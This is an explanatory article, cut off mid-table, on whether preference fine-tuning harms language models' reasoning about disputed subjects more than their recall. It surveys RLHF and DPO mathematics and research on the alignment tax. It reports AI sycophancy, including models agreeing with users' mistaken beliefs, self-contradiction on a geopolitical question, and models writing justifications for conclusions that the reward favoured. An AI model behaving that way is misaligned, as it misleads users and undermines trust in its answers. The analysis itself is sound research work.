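# Does preference-based fine-tuning harm a language model's reasoning more than its factual recall?

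## What does preference-based fine-tuning change, and what is the claim about reasoning?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage in training large language models. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the better one. The judgements come from people or, in many recent projects, from another language model. This stage does much to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that keeps to the question, stays polite and declines some requests. Some critics suspect that training a model towards answers people like also makes it worse at reasoning about moral, political and other disputed subjects, without making its recall of facts worse.

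That suspicion combines four claims: that the model's performance declines, that preference training causes the decline, that reasoning declines more than recall, and that performance declines more on disputed subjects than on neutral ones. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these claims for evidence for all of them.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result is called a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on the later stages of training, stresses that a base model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the same style, since both continuations occur in the text it learned from.

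Pretraining takes most of the computing time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the intermediate versions from every stage. For the larger model, pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. One of the follow-up stages included instructions and written-out reasoning, so even a "base model" may have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

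The training stages that come next are together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference-based fine-tuning, it learns from judgments about which answers to the same prompt are better. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which doesn't use preference judgments. The model earns a reward only if a check confirms its result, for instance that the final number matches the known answer or that the code passes its tests.

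RLVR needs answers that a program can check, which limits the subjects it can cover. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on two open Swiss models, lists roughly 349,000 samples in the models' RLVR mixture, covering mathematics, code, formatting instructions, puzzles, tables and images. The closest thing to a disputed subject is a set of 1,600 law examination questions. A pipeline like this one uses almost entirely neutral material to train the model directly for correct conclusions, so the model has to learn how to handle moral or political questions from pretraining, SFT and preference-based fine-tuning.

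The order of the stages varies between developers. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 go through SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR, whereas Apertus goes through RLVR before preference tuning. "Before preference tuning" therefore refers to different starting points in different projects.

The source of the preferences varies too. For the larger Apertus model, a judge model scored answers from 24 models on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the developers paired the best-scoring answer with the worst. Both Apertus models then went through an online round, in which the model being trained wrote all the candidate answers and a smaller judge scored them for helpfulness alone. The smaller Apertus model had one further stage, on 8,354 value-laden safety prompts. The judge criticised each answer using a published charter of principles, and the model learned to answer as if it had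 seen that criticism. This method uses feedback but doesn't compare two answers, so it is related to preference training but not a pure case of it.

SFT may also make a finished assistant handle a political argument worse than its base model does. The Apertus SFT data, for example, include refusal-style safety examples, whose answers the developers had one model rewrite and another check. To tell whether SFT or preference training caused the decline, a researcher has to compare the versions of the model saved before and after the preference stage. All three of these projects publish those versions, but most commercial developers do not.

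### What the training rewards

The older of the two main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out as follows. The SFT model writes two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, to a prompt *x*, and a human labeller picks one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score *r*(*x*, *y*). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, on which the probability that a labeller prefers *y*₁ is

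$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise this quantity:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

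- π_θ is the language model in training, θ stands for its adjustable parameters, and π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it answers prompt *x* with *y*.
- 𝔼 is an average, over prompts *x* from the training set 𝒟 and over answers *y* that the model itself writes.
- *r*_φ is the reward model, with parameters φ of its own.
- π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model.
- 𝔻_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over the new model's answers, and it is zero when the two models agree.
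- β sets the price of moving away. A large β keeps the model close to where it started.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. The starting point is a known result: the model that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big),$$

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives β log(π_r / π_ref) plus β log *Z*(*x*), a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that term cancels, and the preferences can train the language model directly. What remains is an implicit score for each answer,

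$$s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which is positive when the model in training gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does. Training lowers the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The new symbols are *y*_w for the preferred ("winning") answer and *y*_l for the rejected ("losing") one, and 𝒟 is now a set of such pairs with their prompts. With β = 0.1, the value in the online Apertus round, the loss starts at 0.693, because the two models agree and both scores are zero. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls only to 0.626, so it still pushes the two probabilities further apart. This push is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

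Neither formula includes a term for truth. The reward reflects what the labellers or the judge preferred, so training favours sound reasoning or soothing answers depending on which they prefer. The preference also applies to the answer as a whole. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning leads DPO to lower the probability of the entire output. RLHF also scores only the finished answer, although its learning algorithm then assigns credit to individual tokens.

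The formula for the ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward. A disliked answer becomes rare, but its probability never reaches zero, and an answer that the reference model would never give cannot appear. On paper, then, any harm from preference training would come from reweighting what the model could already produce. Rafailov and colleagues describe the aim similarly, saying that a model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds but should not assert it half the time.

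Actual training only approximates that ideal. It changes parameters that the network also uses for other tasks, and the KL term measures changes in the model's outputs only on the training prompts, so it does not directly protect skills that those prompts never exercise. The mathematics therefore makes it plausible that preference training merely hides some reasoning ability, but it does not rule out that some is lost.

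### Recall, reasoning and disputed subjects

Factual recall means producing a fact learned in training, with no inference beyond understanding the question. Reasoning means reaching a conclusion from premises or evidence by steps that someone else can check.

Questions about fertiliser, a subject few people argue about, can test either recall or reasoning. "Which three nutrients does the label N-P-K refer to?" tests recall (the answer is nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium). A reasoning question might be: "If this fertiliser worked, treated fields would yield more than untreated ones. They do not yield more. Does it follow that the fertiliser does not work?" The answer is yes. The argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, although one can doubt the first premise because farmers may treat their poorest fields.

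For a disputed subject such as the death penalty in the United States, a recall item could be: "In which year did the Supreme Court decide *Gregg v. Georgia*, the case that let executions resume?" (1976). The reasoning item can copy the fertiliser argument: "If the death penalty deterred murder, states that have it would have lower murder rates than states that do not. Their rates are not lower. Does it follow that the death penalty does not deter murder?" The two arguments have the same form, the same right answer and the same weak spot in the first premise. A model shows the pattern the critics have in mind if it got both reasoning items right before preference training but gets only the fertiliser item right afterwards.

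Developers routinely distinguish recall from reasoning, but not very consistently. Lambert and colleagues treat them as separate skills with separate benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They classify GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as a test of knowledge and AGIEval, which draws on human exams, as a test of reasoning, while Xu and colleagues do the opposite.

One reason is that most reasoning uses recalled facts. The deterrence item above supplies its premises; a version that required the model to recall the figures would also test memory. Recall can also depend on thinking before answering. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models that write out their thinking first can recall simple facts that they otherwise effectively cannot, even though such facts need no reasoning steps. The paper attributes this partly to the extra computation that the additional tokens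 allow and partly to related facts, which prime the right one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) looked only at facts that a model had demonstrably stored. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3. A tuning stage that led a model to think less before answering could therefore lower its recall score without erasing any facts.

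What looks like reasoning can also be recall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites work by Dziri and colleagues in which models scored well on multi-step tasks by matching patterns, which failed when the problems were changed systematically. This is probably a bigger problem for disputed subjects than for neutral ones. The standard arguments for and against the death penalty, for example, are common in newspapers, textbooks and web forums, so a model that produces one fluently may be repeating it. A good answer is little evidence of reasoning unless the test item is unfamiliar or contains an unexpected twist.

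It is also unclear whether recall and reasoning use separate components of the network, and *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) treats this as an open question. If they share most of their components, it is harder to explain how fine-tuning could damage reasoning without affecting recall, but still easy to explain how it could change which answers the model tends to give.

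Disputed questions are also of two kinds. Some are value-laden, such as "Is the death penalty just?" The answer depends on what one values, so a tester can't mark it right or wrong, and a model that sets out both sides or declines to choose has not thereby failed at reasoning. Others are empirical, such as "Has human activity caused most of the warming since 1950?" People divide over this question along political lines, but the answer is yes, and a tester can mark a model's response accordingly.

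A tester can still mark the validity of arguments on value-laden subjects. For example, "All killing is wrong; execution is killing; so execution is wrong" is valid, and supporters of the death penalty have to admit this even though they reject the first premise. Whether the death penalty deters murder is an empirical question with an answer, but the available evidence may be too weak to reveal it. In such a case, the tester can make the question fair by supplying a set of data and asking what those data support.

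### Four hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that preference training causes no loss of ability, and that any weakness or slant on disputed subjects is a bias the base model picked up from human text.

Another hypothesis is a general alignment tax, a broad loss of ability caused by training a model to behave as its developers want. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) use the term in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* for the forgetting of pretrained abilities during RLHF, which they observed in a small open model. The loss might be greater for reasoning than for recall, but the hypothesis predicts only that it is no greater on disputed subjects than on neutral ones.

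Taken literally, the critics' claim is selective impairment, meaning that the model can no longer reason as well about disputed material but keeps its other abilities. Under suppression without impairment, the answers also get worse, but the model can still do the reasoning that its usual answers do not show.

The table gives the change that each hypothesis predicts between a model just before preference training and the same model just after it.

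| Hypothesis | Recall, neutral | Reasoning, neutral | Recall, disputed | Reasoning, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, or inherited bias | No change | No change | No change | No change; any bias was there before |
| General alignment tax | Falls | Falls, perhaps by more than recall | Falls as on neutral items | Falls as on neutral items |
| Selective impairment | No change | No change | No change | Falls, and stays low however one asks |
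| Suppression without impairment | No change | No change | No change, or falls in usual answers only | Falls in usual answers, and recovers when one asks differently |

Scores often rise during post-training, and Ettinger and colleagues report gains at every stage for their reasoning model. "No change" in the table therefore means no difference from the general trend, and a selective loss could appear as a smaller gain. The hypotheses can also be true at the same time. A model might lose a little ability across all tasks and also suppress some political reasoning.

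Selective impairment and suppression predict nearly the same scores on an ordinary test. A researcher can distinguish them only by trying to elicit the missing reasoning in other ways. The most commonly cited evidence, a finished assistant's poor answers to political questions, is even weaker. Without an earlier version of the same model and a matching set of neutral questions for comparison, such answers are consistent with every row of the table.

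## How could rewarding preferred answers harm reasoning about disputed subjects?

An early version of the claim concerned chess. In "AI #33", a 2023 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that played at a rating of about 1800, the level of a strong club player. He reported that it shared its underlying model with ChatGPT but had learned to follow instructions without RLHF. A commentator he quoted took this as strong evidence that ChatGPT had lost its ability to play because of RLHF. Some months earlier, the same commentator had suggested how such a loss could happen: if training penalises consistency and logical entailment, the effect will spread beyond the questions a technology reporter might ask.

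Mowshowitz argued that when developers use RLHF to steer a model away from damaging answers to certain questions, they necessarily "reinforce against accurate maps and logical consistency in the general case" unless they take special care to prevent it. He reasoned that a model learns every lesson in the feedback, including unintended ones. He added that damage to the consistency of a model's outputs might extend to logic the model doesn't show the user.

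This prediction is broader than the suspicion about disputed subjects. It fits a general alignment tax, because the damage starts with awkward questions but supposedly appears in chess. The evidence from chess is also weak. ChatGPT treats a game as a message to answer rather than a text to continue, and that difference alone might make it play worse.

A commenter objected to the word "necessarily", calling RLHF a crude method that changes the network in every direction that credit assignment (working out what earned a reward) reaches. The commenter guessed that even if discouraging damaging answers must harm some good reasoning, RLHF probably does more harm than it has to, and later methods could do the same job with less. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about chess, where any damage is a side effect. It is a weaker answer where raters dislike the conclusion of a sound argument,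 because the reward then directly discourages the reasoning. A more precise method would preserve the model's chess ability, but it would also remove the argument more efficiently.

### Conclusions that did not carry forward

*Ideologies Embed Taboos Against Common Knowledge Formation* (Ben Hoffman, 2026) reports conversations that come closer to the critics' pattern. Hoffman asked Anthropic's Claude about missile strikes that Iran had launched in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. By his account, Claude's analysis led to the conclusion that Iran had aimed at military targets, and that civilian damage came from inaccuracy and debris from intercepted missiles. When this conclusion was next needed as a premise, Claude produced an unsupported claim and a paragraph of filler. For roughly ten turns, xAI's Grok both affirmed and denied that the targets were exclusively military. ChatGPT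 answered the same question directly.

ChatGPT instead had trouble reasoning about safe cooking temperatures for chicken. The familiar American guideline is to cook poultry to 165°F (74°C), but a lower temperature kills as many bacteria if the meat stays there long enough. Given official data on times and temperatures, ChatGPT could follow the calculation and eventually accepted 145°F (63°C) as safe with a threefold margin, but it drifted back towards 160–165°F with each new turn. Cooking temperature is rarely a moral or political issue, so if the pattern is real, it is not confined to disputed subjects.

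Claude wrote most of the diagnosis in the post. Hoffman pasted in a summary that Claude had written and then revised after fresh Claude chats criticised it. He said he was citing the models as experimental subjects, not as authorities. The summary traces the behaviour to stories in the training data in which one party breaks the rules and everyone else merely reacts. That explanation points to pretraining at least as much as to preference training.

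One reader suggested to him that developers explicitly train models to hedge about wars and food safety. A clever argument can make a dangerous way of preparing food sound reasonable, so it makes some sense for a model to fall back on the accepted rule. He replied that such training should produce open hedging, whereas he had seen misread questions, contradictions and changes of subject. He thought it more likely that RLHF had penalized certain conclusions, though he conceded that training on text by people with the same taboos might be enough to cause these failures.

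Another reader of the Claude transcript could not find the taboo. The paragraph Hoffman found glitchy was about the Iranian regime's crackdown on protesters, not its choice of missile targets. Claude accepted his complaint at once and only later specified what had gone wrong. On this reading, the paragraph was muddled because the exchange was confused, not because of a taboo.

Claude's readiness to agree is a problem for the whole method, because a model that changes its answer under insistence may have reasoned its way to the new answer or simply given in. In a footnote, Hoffman withdraws the summary's statement that ChatGPT had answered "correctly". He could vouch only that ChatGPT immediately gave the answer that Claude and Grok gave after he pressed them. He does note that he began with the opposite impression, that Iran was hitting civilian sites on purpose, so his first questions probably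 pushed the models toward that view.

It was also unclear whether the chats that reviewed the summary were really "fresh". One reader recalled that Claude's incognito mode still loads a user's custom instructions and can search earlier conversations, but became less certain after learning that a support chatbot had said otherwise. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 prompts designed to elicit unwarranted agreement, and measured "inappropriate agreement", the failure to challenge a claim that needed correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the prompt raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else changed it little. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. If the user's settings carried over, they could therefore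 have made the reviewing chats too favourable to the summary, but they don't explain well why models originally resisted a conclusion that their user was pressing on them.

The conversations are best read as suggesting a hypothesis to test. They include no comparison between a model and its own earlier version, so they cannot show which stage of training was responsible.

### How a reward for the answer reaches the reasoning

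Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used in a training experiment, shows how a score for a whole answer affects the steps inside it. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a judge gives each answer *i* a score *r*ᵢ. The algorithm turns the scores into "advantages":

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)+\epsilon}$$

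The mean and standard deviation (sd) are calculated from the group's scores, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If three answers score −1, 0 and +1, their advantages are about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Training then makes the tokens in the best answer more likely and the tokens in the worst answer less likely.

Suppose the lowest-scoring answer is the earlier argument from murder rates that the death penalty does not deter, and the judge marked it down for its conclusion. The inference is valid, but the answer gets the same −1.22 as it would for faulty reasoning.

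Much of this should average out, because the same form of argument also occurs in answers that raters like, such as answers about fertiliser, where each step gets a positive advantage. Over many prompts, the updates to the shared pattern cancel out, or reinforce it overall if raters usually like sound reasoning. The remaining updates discourage whatever is peculiar to the disliked answers.

A model could respond to that push in different ways. It might become less likely to state one particular conclusion, which would be suppression. It might become less likely to argue to any verdict on the death penalty, which would be selective impairment only if it could no longer make the inference on that subject however it was asked. Or it might become worse at this form of inference on every subject, as Mowshowitz's version requires. Training probably produces suppression most easily, because the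 reward depends most directly on the conclusion. There appears to be no published test of whether preference training lowers the probability of valid steps in this way. However, *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to write justifications for conclusions that the reward favoured.

All this assumes that raters mark down sound arguments. They might do so because comparing a conclusion with their own opinion is easier than checking the steps. They might also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user against the facts or good judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests two reasons for this. A rater may find the agreeing answer more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and favour the answer that matches it. The paper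 conjectures that if shared beliefs matter much, ratings from people who wrote the prompts themselves will produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent raters.

Sycophancy and partisan bias lead to different errors. A sycophantic model tells a supporter of the death penalty that it deters murder and tells an opponent that it does not. A model with a partisan lean gives both the same slanted answer. Testers may miss sycophancy if their prompts never state an opinion.

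Learning to hedge could harm a model's reasoning even if no rater dislikes a particular conclusion. Raters who disagree about abortion may all tolerate an answer that sets out both sides, so hedging is the safe choice on such prompts. If the model learns to hedge whenever a prompt sounds political, it will also hedge on whether human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950, which is a question with an answer. But this doesn't explain why reasoning would suffer more than recall, because the habit should also affect recall questions on the same subjects unless the model distinguishes them by their form. Perhaps it does, since asking for the year of a court decision looks little like asking whether the decision was right.

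### A worked example

The formula for the ideal result of RLHF multiplies each answer's reference probability by *e*^(*r*/β) and rescales the results. We can use it to see under which assumptions RLHF would harm reasoning and spare recall. The numbers below are invented, with β = 1.

| Question | Answer | Before | Reward | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, disputed | Valid argument, unwelcome conclusion | 50% | −1 | 18% |
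| Reasoning, disputed | Non-committal answer | 30% | 0 | 29% |
| Reasoning, disputed | Flawed argument, welcome conclusion | 20% | +1 | 53% |
| Recall | Correct fact | 80% | +1 | 92% |
| Recall | Wrong fact | 20% | 0 | 8% |

For the disputed question, the three products are 0.5 × *e*⁻¹ = 0.184, 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 and 0.2 × *e* = 0.544. They add up to 1.028, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Training changes the most likely answer from a valid argument to a flawed one, while also improving recall.

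Shapira and colleagues derive an exact expression for such a shift. If an undesirable kind of answer has probability *p* before training, its probability changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over the undesirable answers, *m*₀ is the same average over the others, and *Z* is the total used for scaling. (They write β for what is 1/β here, which makes no difference when β = 1.) For the flawed argument this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.718 − 0.605) / 1.028, or about 0.33, which is the rise from 20% to 53%.

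The damage comes from the rewards, and nothing in the formula treats reasoning differently from recall. If the raters cared only about validity, and gave +1 to the valid argument and −1 to the flawed one, the valid argument would rise from 50% to 78%. Real raters probably care about both. Let *a* be the reward for a sound argument and *b* the reward for a welcome conclusion. The valid argument with the unwelcome conclusion then earns *a*, and the flawed one with the welcome conclusion earns *b*. Training multiplies the odds of the valid argument against the flawed one by

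$$e^{(a-b)/\beta}.$$

The odds fall only if a welcome conclusion gets a higher reward than a sound argument. In the table, its reward is two points higher, which cuts the odds from 2.5:1 to about 0.34:1. The size of the drop also depends on β. With the same rewards, the valid argument's probability would fall only to 43% at β = 5, but almost to zero at β = 0.1.

Recall does well in the table because the raters reward the correct fact. But some facts are unwelcome, and if the raters gave −1 to the correct fact and +1 to a comforting falsehood, recall would fall from 80% to 35%. The critics therefore have to assume that raters are more willing to reward facts they dislike than arguments they dislike. That is plausible for a date that anyone can look up, but less so for a politically charged statistic.

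The same contrast between recall and reasoning could also arise from how sure the model was before tuning. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the model is nearly certain, and Shapira and colleagues point out that a confident model is largely protected from the effect. If the model starts at 99% on the correct fact and the raters punish that answer as harshly as before, recall falls only to 93%. A well-known fact would therefore survive tuning that overturned an argument the model was less sure of, even if the raters treated the two alike.

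### Do raters and reward models favour agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides early evidence that preference data rewards agreement with the user. It estimates how well each of 23 features predicts which of two answers people preferred in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

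In newer work, the preference for agreement appears weaker and varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model grade how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. They then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The difference was +10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, +8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote between models, and +1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

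Agreement is often right, so they also separated the claims by type:

| User's claim | Anthropic data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Among contested claims, raters in all three sets favoured agreement more on moral matters than on factual ones. This supports the idea that disputed subjects attract a special reward, but only weakly, because agreeing with a contested moral claim need not involve bad reasoning. Where agreement was clearly wrong, Chatbot Arena voters favoured it strongly and Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it, so the reward evidently depends a great deal on who rates the answers and what instructions they are given.

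A preference in the data affects a model only if the reward model learns it. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions to which they added a user's mistaken suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had an SFT model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the final answer more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. An RLHF version of the model was also more sycophantic than the SFT version.

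That comparison isolates the preference stage, which few others do. But its questions came from collections such as TriviaQA, which mainly test recall. The model became less likely to give the correct fact to a user who had suggested a wrong one. Much of the evidence on sycophancy is of this kind. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, across seven model families. Such results support the claim that preferences can reward the wrong answer, but they are also evidence against the claim that recall is unharmed, at least when the user has voiced an opinion.

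Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the effect of the reward directly. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO, using a language model as the judge. In one version, the judge's scoring instructions emphasised a value such as supportiveness, and in the other they suppressed it. For "social harmony", for example, they told the judge to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the values emphasised and 36.9% with them suppressed. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, and it was positive for all 20 values. The effect is small, however, and the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to produce it. For 20 values chosen at random, some gaps were positive and others negative.

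Across the 14 finished models in their other experiment, inappropriate agreement without any user profile ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. The low end supports the commenter who replied to Mowshowitz, since some developers have evidently built useful assistants that almost never agree in this way. Such agreement averaged 34.2% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. People arguing about politics may often sound closed to disagreement. If so, disputed subjects would lead to more sycophancy even if training had treated every subject alike.

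### Do reward models favour particular conclusions?

Partisan bias requires that some conclusions receive higher rewards regardless of who is asking. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested for this using 13,855 pairs of short political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three public reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. This lean was strong on climate but reversed on taxation.

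More surprisingly, a similar political lean appeared without preference data. The researchers trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, on topics such as everyday facts and science, after removing the small amount of political content they found. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, left-leaning statements scored higher than right-leaning ones. Differences in wording did not seem to explain most of this, and the researchers left the cause open. On climate, left-leaning statements may have scored higher partly because they were more often accurate, in which case the higher score is not an error.

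A later paper, *EVALUESTEER* (2025), similarly reports that reward models favour secular over traditional values and more liberal positions on moral issues such as abortion. It also finds that they give more weight to an answer's style than to the values it expresses.

Preference training can also pass on some of these leanings without any rater having expressed them. A reward model normally starts as a language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that it keeps some of that model's values. The paper compares two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version rated variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version rated variants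 of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings.

In the terms of the worked example, these studies suggest that *b*, the reward for a welcome conclusion, is above zero on many political topics. They do not measure *a*, the reward for a sound argument, because Fulay and colleagues scored statements without any reasoning, and Christian and colleagues scored single words. A reward model could favor left-leaning statements every time and still score a valid conservative argument above an invalid progressive one. The critics' claim requires the invalid progressive argument to score higher, and the published work does not compare the two.

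The evidence on hedging is more indirect. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined a reward model before and after training on 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons, and estimated how much various features of a text added to its score. After training, the model rewarded refusals, a positive tone and eloquence, along with helpfulness. A harmless text scored about 2.1 points more than a harmful one, on a scale running roughly from −8.5 to 6.2. In 26% of the pairs, the model still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected, partly, it seems, because the human choices were noisy. Rewarding refusals may well make a model more cautious, but declining to help with something harmful is different from hedging on a question that has an answer, and no published study appears to have measured whether refusing leads to hedging.

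## On neutral subjects, does reasoning lose more than factual recall?

A general alignment tax might reduce a model's arithmetic ability more than its recall of trivia. A tuned model could then argue badly about the death penalty and still know the date of *Gregg v. Georgia*, for reasons unrelated to the political subject.

On neutral subjects, reasoning sometimes loses more than recall, but not consistently. In the most direct comparison, preference training lowered one model's score on arithmetic problems by nearly ten points and its score on a knowledge test by only one. The same kind of training improved a second model's arithmetic and left its knowledge score unchanged. Safety training, a related practice with its own literature, tends to lower both kinds of score. Some kinds of fine-tuning raise recall, so it is not a fixed baseline.

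### Early measurements

Early studies of the alignment tax compared a model's scores on standard language tests before and after training. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports a mild tax for Sparrow, a dialogue model with 70 billion parameters. Two kinds of reward model guided its training. One was trained on about 73,000 comparisons of answers, and the other estimated whether an answer broke any of 23 rules, including ones against stereotypes, conspiracy theories and medical advice.

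Sparrow's developers compared it with the underlying model, which was only prompted to act as an assistant. Sparrow scored negligibly lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and no lower on TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt a model to repeat popular misconceptions. Neither test requires long chains of reasoning, so Sparrow's reasoning could have got worse without much effect on either score.

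Lin and colleagues found larger losses in a much smaller model, OpenLLaMA-3B. They based their procedure on the one Ouyang and colleagues used in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, and compared scores just before and just after RLHF. In their version of RLHF, the language model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the language model trained on that answer. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation got steadily worse. Scores on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell.

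The tests do not separate reasoning from knowledge, so the results don't show that reasoning declined first, even though the common-sense group includes school science questions. One of the two reading tests, SQuAD, mostly requires the model to find a phrase in a passage, which takes neither stored facts nor much inference. The other, DROP, requires it to count or compare things that the passage mentions, and translation is a different skill from either.

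What the study does show is that some of the tax was avoidable. A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that training changes, and Lin and colleagues simply averaged the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{0}+\alpha\,\theta$$

θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after RLHF, and α is the share given to θ. For a given reward, averaging the weights this way kept more of the old abilities than nearly every other method tested, including stopping training early and penalising large changes in the weights. Mixing in pretraining text did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data.

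A refined version gives different layers of the network different values of α. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate against GPT-4 also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%. Zephyr therefore recovered some of its old abilities without becoming a worse assistant. That counts against Mowshowitz's view that the preferences necessarily cause such damage, at least for these skills.

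### One recipe, two models

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge and arithmetic before and after preference tuning. They applied SFT to Qwen and Llama base models using a set of conversations, then DPO using UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons that emphasises helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. During DPO they froze the original network and trained only one added layer, so that a single model could answer with or without the effect of the preferences.

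This design also lets a user choose a strength in between, or beyond. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Zhu and colleagues mix two sets of logits:

$$h=\lambda\,h_{\mathrm{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

With λ = 0 the model behaves like the SFT model, and with λ = 1 it behaves like the DPO model. With λ = 2 the formula doubles every change DPO made to the logits. If DPO raised a token's logit from 2.0 to 2.5, λ = 2 gives 3.0. Scaling the changes by λ approximates dividing β by λ in the RLHF objective, so λ = 2 roughly halves the penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

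The scores are percentages. CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems in words.

| Model | λ | MMLU | CMMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
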